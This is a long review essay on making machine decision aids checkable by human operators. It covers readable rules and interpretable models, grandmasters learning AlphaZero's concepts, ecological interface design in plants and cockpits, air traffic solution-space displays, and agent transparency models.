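Cheaper computers make up for a program that runs slowly, but not for one that gets the diagnosis wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unreadable aid misdiagnoses two plant faults in every hundred and a readable one misdiagnoses four. Suppose also that operators catch none of the unreadable aid's mistakes, because they have nothing to check. The readable aid then leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected only if operators catch more than half of its mistakes, without overruling it when it is right. Michie and Johnston offer no measurements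 of whether operators would do this.

They ask for readability only in some cases. For tasks of low or middling complexity, a program "can be as much of a 'black box' as it chooses". A manager whose computer schedules jobs better than any person could has little reason to look inside it. Tables of plain facts are also tolerable. A chemist who learns from such a table that an unknown compound is a certain steroid will be annoyed to get no reason, but the annoyance may lead to a new theory that explains why.

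Michie and Johnston want machines to reason in human concepts for two kinds of task, those so difficult that person and machine have to solve them together and those that involve lives or the running of an economy. They worry most about relying on a table of actions in the second kind. They imagine an air traffic system that sends East Coast flights to Dallas for no visible reason, or grounds planes that seem safe. The system might have found a good but puzzling strategy, like separating king and rook in chess, or it might have broken down. The supervisors cannot tell which, and asking the system again produces the same instruction. For this reason, Michie and Johnston want people to be able to refute a machine's decisions as well as read them.

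They also report a practical problem with programs that don't give reasons. One program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain could not explain itself, and doctors kept using it only because their superiors insisted, even though it could have saved lives. Mycin, a program that advised on infections, could show how it had reached a conclusion. The comparison is suggestive, but the two programs differed in many other ways, and doctors' reluctance to use a program is not evidence that they would have made better use of one whose reasoning they could follow.

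### The technomorphic view

Michie and Johnston call the opposing position technomorphic. It holds that brains and computers have different strengths, so the best method for one will seldom be the best for the other. The world chess champion can't hold a tree of a million positions in mind, and meteorologists can't solve partial differential equations in their heads, but on this view that is no reason to build the same weaknesses into a computer.

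Tools often work better than the body because they work on different principles. Vlaanderen (1994) writes in *The Mismatch Between Human and Machine Knowledge* that nobody calls a hammer an artificial fist or a wheel an artificial leg. Thompson's full chess program, Belle, contained little knowledge of chess but could defeat 499 out of every 500 players. The computed table in ACAS X is another example.

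Thompson's table also supports the technomorphs in a way that Michie and Johnston don't discuss. "Never separate king and rook" is a human concept, and the table showed how often it is wrong. A program that had to reason with that rule would have defended worse, and the masters would have found its play easy to follow because they followed the same mistaken rule. Some of the rules of thumb that operators use must be wrong too, so making a machine think as they do can remove one of the main reasons for having it, which is to avoid their mistakes.

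Michie and Johnston reply that the technomorphs count only the efficiency of the machine. Vlaanderen reaches a similar position, although she rejects the imitation of human intelligence as a goal. She wants the program's way of handling information to be compatible with its users' because so much of the work consists of people and program interacting. The technomorphs therefore seem to have the stronger argument only where nobody has to check the answer or take over the task, as in collision avoidance, and not in the search for a leak.

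### Finding out what the human concepts are

To build a machine that reasons as experts do, someone must find out how experts reason. In the 1980s engineers usually tried to do this by interviewing them. The engineers put the results into expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules and can list the rules they used. Michie and Johnston saw such programs as a first step towards the human window.

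The interviews with experts often failed because people lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) suggested that any psychologist could have explained this. A skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds but needs several minutes to mark the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard, and makes mistakes. Michie's rule of thumb was that experts who recognise a situation and act on it in less than a second can explain nothing about how they do it, but if the cycle takes more than a minute, an interviewer can probably extract some of the strategy.

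He therefore recommended collecting experts' decisions and having a computer work out rules that reproduce them. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, pursued the same aim of developing concepts automatically from examples. In Michie's experience, the resulting programs could justify their decisions more fully than the experts they had learned from, which he called "superarticulacy". His most striking case was KARDIO, in which Ivan Bratko and colleagues derived a complete set of rules for reading electrocardiograms from a logical model of the heart. Until then, cardiologists had relied largely on trained intuition for much of this reading.

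The "human concepts" in such a program can therefore be rules that an expert can understand and check when they are written down. They are not the rules the expert follows mentally, since nobody knows what those are. This requirement is less demanding than thinking as people do, and it is probably the one that matters for an operator.

Readable rules can also become too numerous to check. Michie mentions with approval an expert system for Siemens that contained more than 30,000 rules. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take more than 80 hours. An operator could easily follow the five or six rules that a single diagnosis might use, but would have no practical way of knowing whether a rule that should have applied was missing.

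### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a related argument about machine learning in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She calls a model interpretable if people can read it directly, as they can a short list of rules or a points system that fits on a card. One of her examples uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

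Rudin argues against using a second, simpler model to explain a black box. If the two models agreed in every case, the simpler one could replace the black box. If they agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong about the black box in the other 10 percent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Michie assumed that readability reduces performance and thought it worth the loss, but Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth. She argues that with structured data whose variables are meaningful, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. She reasons that a limited set of data usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Finding it can take a lot of computing and a lot of knowledge of the field.

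The dispute is partly about which problems count as typical. A plant's levels, flows and temperatures are the kind of variables Rudin has in mind, so a leak detector made of readable rules may well be just as accurate. Photographs and raw vibration signals are harder, because a single pixel or sample means nothing on its own. Chess is a difficult case for her view, because its inputs are clearly meaningful (pieces on squares), yet nobody has written a short list of rules that plays nearly as well as AlphaZero.

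A compromise is to let a neural network process the raw data but make it base its answer only on human concepts. Koh and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their network grades arthritis from a knee X-ray by first estimating features that a radiologist would name, such as bone spurs, and then working out the grade from those estimates alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and a doctor could correct an estimate and see the grade change. An operator could likewise tell a decision aid that the level gauge is sound and see whether the diagnosis changed. But Mahinpei and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the estimates in such networks can carry information unrelated to their labels. A score labelled "bone spur" may partly reflect something else, which could mislead a doctor more than an unlabelled score would.

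Networks can also learn to represent human concepts without being trained to do so. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it had learned entirely by playing against itself. This gives some reason to hope that good play and human concepts coincide.

Later work suggests that human and machine concepts coincide only up to a point. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Even a concept that researchers can detect in a network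 may not affect its choice of move. So far, the evidence from chess supports Michie's belief that the strongest play lies partly outside human concepts.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If a machine can't always use human concepts, people might learn the machine's. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four of the best chess players in the world. Their experiment is directly relevant to Michie and Johnston's claim that people's mental structures cannot change.

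Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured and compared it with lines that the search had rejected. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the good line from the bad ones. In the simplest case, this means finding the list of numbers v that solves

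minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

The vector zₜ⁺ is the network's activity t moves into the favoured line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The product v · z measures how strongly the candidate concept is present. Keeping the sum of |vᵢ| small pushes most entries of v to zero, so that v picks out as few features of the network as possible. Setting every entry to zero would also satisfy the inequality, so a useful solution needs some margin between the two sides. When AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

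Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching. For each one, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves, trained it on positions illustrating the concept, and tested it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest and left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

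All four players were grandmasters who held or had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without labels or explanations in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

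| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, which justifies the apparent waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without that pawn move. A player who sees the whole line can make sense of each step. The grandmaster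 who studied this concept improved from a score of zero out of four to two out of four.

The evidence is thin, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge when they call the study a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the scores imply an error of at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts are the sample, which makes the gain much less certain. The player who started lowest gained most and the one who started highest gained least, a pattern that chance would also tend to produce. No comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, so the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think that players at this level search for such moves anyway. The study did make this kind of comparison for the artificial student, which learned much more from the chosen examples than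 from random ones.

Even so, the result counts against Michie and Johnston's firmest claim. If it holds up, people can learn some concepts from a program that nobody designed to be readable. It also suggests a way around the problem of the unreadable tree. The grandmasters saw only a few lines chosen to illustrate one idea, not the whole search. Experts in other fields could probably learn from a similar selection.

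Schut and colleagues could discard 98 percent of their candidate concepts and teach the rest, but an operator has to understand whichever recommendation is on the screen, and many recommendations might depend on concepts like the discarded ones. The grandmasters are also among the strongest players alive, and they studied without having to run a live process. Translating a machine's concepts after the fact therefore looks more useful for training operators months before a fault than for explaining a diagnosis during one.

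Another limitation is that the grandmasters were scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, so the experiment measured how far they had come to agree with the program. That is a reasonable test in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human player. But Michie and Johnston wanted people to be able to refute a machine's decisions, and nobody asked the grandmasters to find a position in which AlphaZero was wrong.

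## The case for showing the controlled process instead of the program

An operator can refute a machine's recommendation by checking it against the controlled process, without following the machine's reasoning. This requires a display that shows how the process works and where its limits are. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out the theory behind such displays.

The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson's work on how people see what their surroundings allow them to do. A driver sees a gap in the traffic as room to move into, without working out distances and closing speeds. A plant operator can't see heat travelling through a pipe, so the designer has to draw it. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), a blog post by a contributor to the method, describes ecological design as a way of exploring the work, with no typical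 look.

### Events that nobody planned for

Vicente and Rasmussen classify events by whether they are familiar to operators and whether designers anticipated them. Familiar events happen often enough for operators to become skilled at handling them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, and designers have supplied a procedure, an automatic control or a decision aid for them. Unanticipated events are new to operators and designers alike, so the operator has to improvise. For example, designers have probably anticipated a leak in the sampling line, but they may not have anticipated one that occurs while the level gauge is also drifting.

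In their view, unanticipated events matter most for safety. Reviews at Risø of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents traced the errors to situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. Designers usually decide what a display should contain by listing possible events and working out what information each one requires. This method can't help with an event that isn't on the list, and a decision aid that matches symptoms to a list of known faults has the same weakness.

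Vicente and Rasmussen start instead from the relations that hold while the plant is working, which they call constraints. For example, water and energy are conserved, and a pump of a certain size moves a certain amount of water. A fault breaks at least one constraint, even if nobody anticipated that fault. To see the break, the operator needs every quantity in the relation. For the pressuriser these are the inflow, the outflow, the temperature and the level, and without the outflow nobody could tell a leak from ordinary drainage. Since nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, the display has to include all those that bear on the plant's goals, which is a demanding requirement.

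Engineers who build automatic fault detectors use the same relations. Their programs calculate the expected level, subtract the measured level and look for a difference. Vicente and Rasmussen leave that comparison to the operator, but an aid and a display can both use the same balance. In *Designing for Situation Awareness*, Mulder, Borst and van Paassen call for a similarly shared representation in the cockpit, one that describes the problem validly for both pilot and automation. If the aid diagnosed a leak while the balance on the screen showed no missing water, the operator would have a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis.

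### Skills, rules and knowledge

The constraints determine what to show. To decide how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen use Rasmussen's division of behaviour into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious thought, like steering a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar sign prompts a known action, such as starting a pump when a level drops below a mark. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from how the plant works. It is slow and prone to error, but it is people's only option when a situation is new.

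People avoid this kind of reasoning when they can. In one of the experiments that Vicente and Rasmussen review, control engineers treated a process as though its parts were connected the way the screen happened to arrange them. In another, people estimated the causes of a failure from a branching diagram with some branches missing, and technical experts overlooked the missing causes just as novices did. A partial display can therefore be worse than none, because people assume it is complete.

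Judging by eye can also help people avoid large errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge sizes either by looking or by doing arithmetic. More of those who calculated got the exact answer, but their answers were spread more than ten times as widely, because a slip in arithmetic can produce any number. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against reading too much into such results, and judging sizes is very different from running a reactor, but an operator who glances at a well-drawn balance is still unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

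Vicente and Rasmussen derive one design principle for each kind of behaviour. To support skills, the display should let operators act directly on the objects on the screen and combine small movements into larger ones. To support rules, each sign on the display should always correspond to the same single constraint of the process. To support reasoning, the display should lay out the whole process, from its purposes down to its equipment, so that operators don't have to hold a model of it in memory.

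Three Mile Island shows why the signs have to correspond to constraints. The operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling circuit from the level in the pressuriser, which normally works. When water in the circuit began to boil, steam took up space and the level no longer indicated how much water there was. The operators kept relying on it, and the display gave no sign that the conditions had changed. Vicente and Rasmussen would have shown the operators directly that the coolant had reached its boiling point. They mention a display by Leo Beltracchi that plots the state of the plant's water and steam on a diagram of temperature and entropy, where the position on the plot shows whether the water is boiling.

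### The abstraction hierarchy in a simulated water heater

Rasmussen laid out the whole process with the abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at several levels, each with its own vocabulary. A reader can move up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how the plant achieves it. For process plants, he used five levels.

The standard example is DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant in which pumps feed two heated tanks through a network of valves. The operator has to deliver as much water as customers demand, at a set temperature for each tank.

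| Level | In DURESS | In the pressuriser example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Meet the demand for water at the set temperatures | Keep the reactor's cooling water under pressure |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy in each tank | Balances of water and heat in the tank and circuit |
| Generalised function | Moving, storing and heating water | Feeding, draining, heating and cooling |
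| Physical function | Settings and capacities of pumps, valves and heaters | State of the pumps, heaters and sampling valve |
| Physical form | Where the equipment is and what it looks like | Where the sampling line runs |

Conventional control rooms show the purposes and the equipment fairly well. They often leave out the abstract function, which is where the operator would see whether the readings make sense together. For one DURESS tank, assuming well-mixed water and no heat lost through the walls, the two balances are

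dM/dt = F_in − F_out

dE/dt = c F_in T_in + q − c F_out T

M is the mass of water in the tank and E is its heat energy, measured relative to water at 0°C. F_in and F_out are the flows into and out of the tank, T_in is the temperature of the incoming water, and q is the heater's power. c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.2 kilojoules. The tank's temperature T is E/(cM).

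Suppose five kilograms of water enter a tank each second at 10°C and leave at 40°C. Holding the temperature steady then takes 4.2 × 5 × 30 = 630 kilowatts. Now the temperature starts to fall, although the heater reads 630 kilowatts and the level and both flows are steady. The mass balance holds, so the tank isn't leaking, but the energy balance doesn't, because on these readings the temperature should stay at 40°C. Without a list of faults, the operator can conclude that either the heater is delivering less than its reading or the incoming water is colder than it should be.

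The ecological display for DURESS shows the balances as shapes so that operators don't have to solve equations during a fault. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes one of these shapes, an animated funnel for the energy in a tank, with lines linking it to the heater and the flows. When the funnel is wider at the top than at the bottom, more energy is entering than leaving, so the stored energy should increase. A similar shape for the pressuriser would have a top and bottom of equal width, but its level would still fall. An operator could see from this that water is missing, without the aid's four hundred simulations.

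Vicente and Rasmussen also argue that the hierarchy fits how experts already search. When researchers recorded electronics repairers and nuclear operators solving problems, they could place each step at a level of the hierarchy, and the steps tended to move from purposes down to parts. A repairer who has traced a dead television to its power supply can ignore every unrelated component. The recordings are weaker evidence than they sound, because levels this broad would probably fit many styles of reasoning.

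### The DURESS experiments

Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, tested the idea on novices and on people trained in the physics of heat and flow. They watched DURESS through a physical display, which showed the goals and equipment settings, and an ecological display, which added the balances and other functions. Some runs were normal, some contained a fault, and some were random sequences that broke the laws of physics. After 25 to 30 seconds, each person recalled the final readings and diagnosed what had happened. To make them reason, Vicente gave them no training in fault diagnosis, no feedback and no hint of which faults to expect.

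Diagnosis was better with the ecological display, mainly among the experts. People who diagnosed well also tended to remember the balances and flows well, but memory for valve and pump settings was not significantly related to diagnosis. Recall was worse on the random runs, much as chess masters lose their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. The ecological display looked the same on random and meaningful runs, so clearer graphics alone can't explain its benefit for memory.

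The experiment supports showing the balances, but only to people who understand what a balance is. Its participants also only watched the plant and did not control it. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month study on DURESS II, an interactive version in which people started up, tuned and shut down the plant and dealt with routine and unusual faults. The study compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Vicente's 2002 review, *Ecological Interface Design: Progress and Challenges*, reports that people detected and diagnosed faults better with the ecological display over those months, but that average speed on normal tasks differed little between the two.

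Practice can also close the gap between displays. In *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017) taught novice pilots to control the speed and path of a simulated aircraft. Those with an ecological display of the aircraft's energy did better at first and behaved more consistently, without reporting more effort. By the end of training, the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the theory reasonably well, because people can learn to hold a flight path from ordinary instruments. The theory predicts a lasting advantage only in events that nobody has practised.

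### Nuclear operators at Halden

The most realistic nuclear test took place at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor plant, who worked in a full simulator of that plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

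Each turbine operator used three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computer version of the plant's old wall panels. The advanced set kept those diagrams and added small trend graphs and other graphics chosen by process experts. The third set was ecological, and all three had the same alarms. The plant's procedures covered the faults in only three of the six scenarios. In each scenario, an alert operator had five to ten minutes to notice that something was going wrong before the first alarm, and operators then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. The crews had about seven hours of training beforehand. An expert watched each run and awarded up to three points for each step of a solution worked out in advance.

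The ecological displays helped before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure. The displays did not clearly differ after the alarm, or at any time in scenarios with a procedure. The effect of the display depended on both the kind of scenario and the phase (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02), and this interaction accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores. Averaged over all scenarios and phases, the displays did not differ significantly.

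The advantage did not last throughout the scenarios without procedures, although Lau and colleagues had expected it to, since an operator still has to reason about an unfamiliar fault after the alarm sounds. One possible reason is that the shared alarms gave every operator a place to start, which removed the main benefit of the ecological displays. The favourable result also rests on only six runs with each display, because each operator met each combination of display and scenario type once. However, the operators had used displays like the traditional set for years and the ecological ones for only a day or two, which should have put the new displays at a disadvantage.

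*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns and colleagues, 2008) reported on situation awareness in the same experiment. On two separate measures, operators using ecological displays had better awareness mainly before the first alarm in scenarios without procedures. In other conditions the displays brought no consistent gain, and their users sometimes did worse on individual measures. The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but both came from the same few people in the same runs. If the result holds up, ecological displays help operators notice an unforeseen problem early, while procedures and alarms do as well in other conditions.

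### Two aircraft on crossing paths

None of these DURESS and Halden studies required operators to judge a machine's recommendation. Air traffic control is a clearer case because controllers often have to decide whether to accept a program's answer.

Aircraft A is flying east at 480 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles east and 36 south of A, at the same altitude, and is flying north at 480 knots. Controllers have to keep them at least five miles apart. The decision aid recommends that A turn ten degrees to the right.

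To find how close they will come, let r be B's position as seen from A, which is 40 miles east and −36 north. Let w be A's velocity minus B's, which is 480 knots east and −480 north. After t hours, the distance between them is the length of r − wt. Its square is

|r|² − 2t(r · w) + t²|w|²

which is smallest when t = (r · w)/|w|². Putting that time back into the expression gives the closest distance

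d = |r_east w_north − r_north w_east| / |w|

For these two aircraft, t is 36,480/460,800 of an hour, or 4.75 minutes, and d is 2.8 miles. They will pass too close.

If A turns right by an angle θ, its velocity becomes 480 cos θ east and −480 sin θ north. Substituting this and simplifying gives

d = 53.8 × |sin(3.0° + θ/2)|

with left turns counted as negative. The 53.8 is the present distance between the aircraft in miles. The 3.0° is the angle by which A's course relative to B already misses B. The turn is halved because the speeds are equal, so each degree that A turns swings its relative course by only half a degree.

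| Turn by A | Closest distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| 20° left | 6.5 |
| 10° left | 1.9 |
| 6° left | almost 0 |
| None | 2.8 |
| 5° right | 5.2 |
| 10° right | 7.5 |

The distance is below five miles whenever 3.0° + θ/2 lies between −5.3° and 5.3°, which rules out headings from about 17 degrees left to about 5 degrees right.

A controller needs none of this arithmetic if the screen shows the blocked headings as a shaded wedge. A's present heading lies inside the wedge, much nearer the right-hand edge, so turning right is the shorter way out. The controller can see why on the map, because B will cross ahead of A and a right turn takes A further behind B. A small left turn would aim A at B, and A would have to turn well past that point before the gap was wide enough again.

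The aid might have reached "turn right" by scoring hundreds of manoeuvres for fuel, delay and risk, but the controller can see that the advice solves the problem without seeing any of those scores. If the aid had recommended ten degrees left, the controller would see that the new heading still lay inside the shading and so didn't solve the problem. Michie and Johnston wanted people to be able to refute a machine's decisions, and here a controller can do so without the machine having to reason in human concepts. The band doesn't show why the aid chose ten degrees when five would do. Explaining that would require a display of the machine's own reasons.

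### Solution-space displays

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built displays on this principle for pilots and controllers. Van Paassen and colleagues contrast them with the usual design, in which one program predicts the closest approach, another chooses an avoidance maneuver, and a designer then adds a screen to display it. Mulder and colleagues report that pilots who tested systems of the usual kind were left with questions like "Why does the automation propose this solution?"

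The Delft display for controllers, the solution space diagram, includes speed as well as heading. An arrow from the selected aircraft points along its heading, and the arrow's length shows its speed. Two arcs mark the slowest and fastest speeds it can fly. Each nearby aircraft adds a wedge of velocities that would bring the two too close, and any velocity between the arcs and outside the wedges is safe. In the example, the controller can see that A could keep its heading and slow to 440 knots, which would leave 5.2 miles between A and B. The controller can also see that passing ahead of B on the same heading would require a speed beyond the outer arc, about 645 knots, which is faster than sound at cruising altitude.

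The Delft group took some time to find the wedge. Whether two aircraft will meet depends on their relative motion, but pilots and controllers think about an aircraft's own heading and speed. The group therefore shifted each wedge by the other aircraft's velocity, so that operators can read it against the heading and speed they control. The group later learned that roboticists had devised much the same construction, and that navies had used a mechanical device for related problems since 1892.

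Trials led the designers to make two changes. Early versions showed the diagram in a separate part of the screen, and people were sometimes confused about which aircraft it described, so the designers laid it over the aircraft on the radar map. Early wedges also assumed that an aircraft could turn instantly, which made headings just outside the edge look safer than they were, so later wedges allow for a normal turn. In tests, van Paassen and colleagues found that pilots seldom just picked the nearest unshaded heading. The pilots used the display to work out how the conflict had arisen, and said they preferred this insight to a display that only gave commands.

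In *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014), Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst studied how controllers using the diagram respond to advice. Some of the supposedly automated advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted these replays more often than advice based on a different solution, but they still rejected some of them. A controller who can see that a recommendation is safe may evidently still reject it, because the diagram usually contains several safe solutions and controllers prefer some over others.

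### Crowded screens and scarce time

Each additional aircraft adds a wedge, and in busy airspace the wedges can cover most of the diagram. Crowding is hard to avoid because the display must show every constraint that matters. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), by Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek, reviews such usability concerns, along with misconceptions about the method, after 25 years of ecological interface design. One misconception, which Mulder and colleagues cite from their work, is that an ecological display should be simple enough to turn a novice into an expert quickly. Their answer is that complex work needs a complex display and that experts are its proper users.

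This is a fair answer for a diagram full of wedges, since the controller ought to know when hardly any safe headings remain, but a poor one for a display that is merely hard to read. The Delft group has produced at least one such display, a different view of the same traffic problem whose shapes van Paassen and colleagues judged too complicated to use. Designers can distinguish the two cases only by running a trial. They can also limit the load by drawing the diagram for one selected aircraft at a time and by choosing a time span. A pilot avoiding a mountain needs to see how quickly the aircraft can climb, while one planning the next three hours does not.

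Some researchers doubt that operators should reason about the process at all when time is short. Schudy and Corker, in *A Situation-Response Model for Intelligent Pilot Aiding*, conclude from accident reports that deep reasoning during an emergency takes pilots' attention away from flying. They want the aid to recognise the type of situation and prompt the response pilots have practised for it.

Schudy and Corker's own example also supports the other side. In 1979 an engine tore away from a DC-10 taking off from Chicago, and the damage retracted some of the slats, the panels on the front of a wing that let it fly slowly. The crew recognised an engine failure and slowed to the speed the procedure required, but the damaged wing stalled at that speed. Schudy and Corker would have had an aid call out a roll emergency. That could have helped, but only because someone later thought of this combination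 of failures. A display of each wing's margin above its stall speed would have covered combinations nobody had thought of, but only if its sensors still worked, and the accident had also disabled the stall warning. A short command probably has a better chance of working in the seconds available.

### Faulty sensors

An ecological display is only as accurate as its measurements. Suppose it places B 36 miles south of A when the true distance is 38. If the controller turns A six degrees right, just outside the shading, the display will show a gap of 5.6 miles, but the true gap will be 4.3. The decision aid would have the same error if it used the same data.

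Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged in 1992 that real readings are noisy, that models are never exact and that some quantities in the upper levels of the hierarchy are not measured by any instrument. Designers can calculate some of these quantities from other readings, but each calculated value depends on all the sensors used to produce it. In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (2004), Reising and Sanderson found that too few sensors can undermine diagnosis with an ecological display in a simulated pasteurising plant.

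A balance can reveal a bad sensor as well as a leak, since either one makes the readings inconsistent. The balance alone can't distinguish between them, so the operator would still need a second level gauge or a test such as closing the sampling valve.

*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a 2017 experiment by Borst and colleagues on this problem in air traffic control. An aid proposed ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft, sometimes using faulty position data. One version of the solution space diagram had extra links showing which aircraft on the radar map produced which part of the diagram. Among 16 participants, the links improved the detection and diagnosis of faults in a complex traffic scenario. They also seemed to encourage people to take over from the automation even when it was working correctly. An operator who can see all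 the safe solutions has less reason to accept the aid's, which helps when the aid is wrong but may also lead the operator to discard good advice.

### The cost of analysis

Designers have to find the constraints and then invent shapes to represent them, and there is no set procedure for the second step. The Delft group needed several years for its traffic displays. Mulder and colleagues call the method difficult, sometimes tedious and easy to fail at, and think it suits engineers better than human factors specialists because most of the work is understanding the physics. In cockpits, a new display also has to fit beside the old ones for years, because regulators certify the instruments and crews train on them.

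In *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System*, Reitsma, van Paassen and Mulder (2019) preferred another method, applied cognitive work analysis, for airline operations, where many systems and organisations interact. They found its model of the work more flexible and easier to extend, and its steps from model to display better defined. Their preference carries some weight because two of the three had spent years on ecological displays. But applied cognitive work analysis also starts from a model of the work and its functions. Their criticism is about how designers should do the analysis, and it does little to weaken the case for showing the process.

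The expense of the analysis is easier to justify when many sites can share the result. All air traffic controllers deal with the geometry of crossing aircraft, so one analysis serves them all, whereas a one-of-a-kind chemical plant has to pay for its own.

### Processes without known laws

Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that designers can't build the hierarchy unless they know the constraints that govern a system and can write them down. Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design*, found that after more than thirty years the method had been remarkably successful where physical laws govern the work, as in process control, but that designers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information.

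Vicente and Rasmussen thought in 1992 that the kind of constraint shouldn't matter in principle, and they pointed to a library search system built on similar ideas that its users liked very much. But the users' approval doesn't show that such a display helps people diagnose faults. A library also has no equivalent of the water balance, a relation that must hold unless something is wrong.

Many decision aids, such as those that forecast demand on an electricity grid, deal with both physical processes and human habits. An ecological display could show how much power each line can carry and how close the forecast demand would bring it to that limit. It could not show whether the forecast itself was sensible, because no conservation law determines how many people will switch on a kettle at half time of a televised match. To judge the forecast, the operator would have to know something about the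 program and the data it learned from.

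## The case for showing the machine's goals, reasons and forecasts

A display of the controlled process shows an operator which actions are safe, but not which of them a machine with its own goals is about to take. Suppose an operator on shore is supervising a ship that steers itself, and another vessel approaches from the port side. The collision regulations require that vessel to give way, and the supervised ship keeps its course and speed. Either the system has correctly worked out that the other vessel must turn, or it has not detected the vessel. The ship behaves the same way in both cases, and by the time the operator can tell which is true, there may be little room left to turn.

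The National Academies see many opportunities for such mismatches, because people and AI systems take in different information and probably interpret it with different models. They want research on how to keep people aware of an AI system's goals, current assignments, next actions, confidence and data quality. This awareness matters more when person and machine hand tasks back and forth during operation, because operators can't rely on training to know a division of labour that changes, so the screen has to show it.

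The argument is weaker for an aid that only recommends. The shaded headings let an air traffic controller reject an unsafe turn without knowing the aid's goals. But if the aid proposed a turn of ten degrees instead of five to avoid a storm that the diagram doesn't show, a controller who reduces the turn to five will make a mistake.

### The agent transparency model

Much of the research on such displays follows a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an "agent", a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence, should show the person supervising it. The model combines an adapted version of Endsley's three levels of awareness with an older framework that describes programs in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

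Level 1 shows the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 shows the agent's reasons, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 shows what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain that forecast is.

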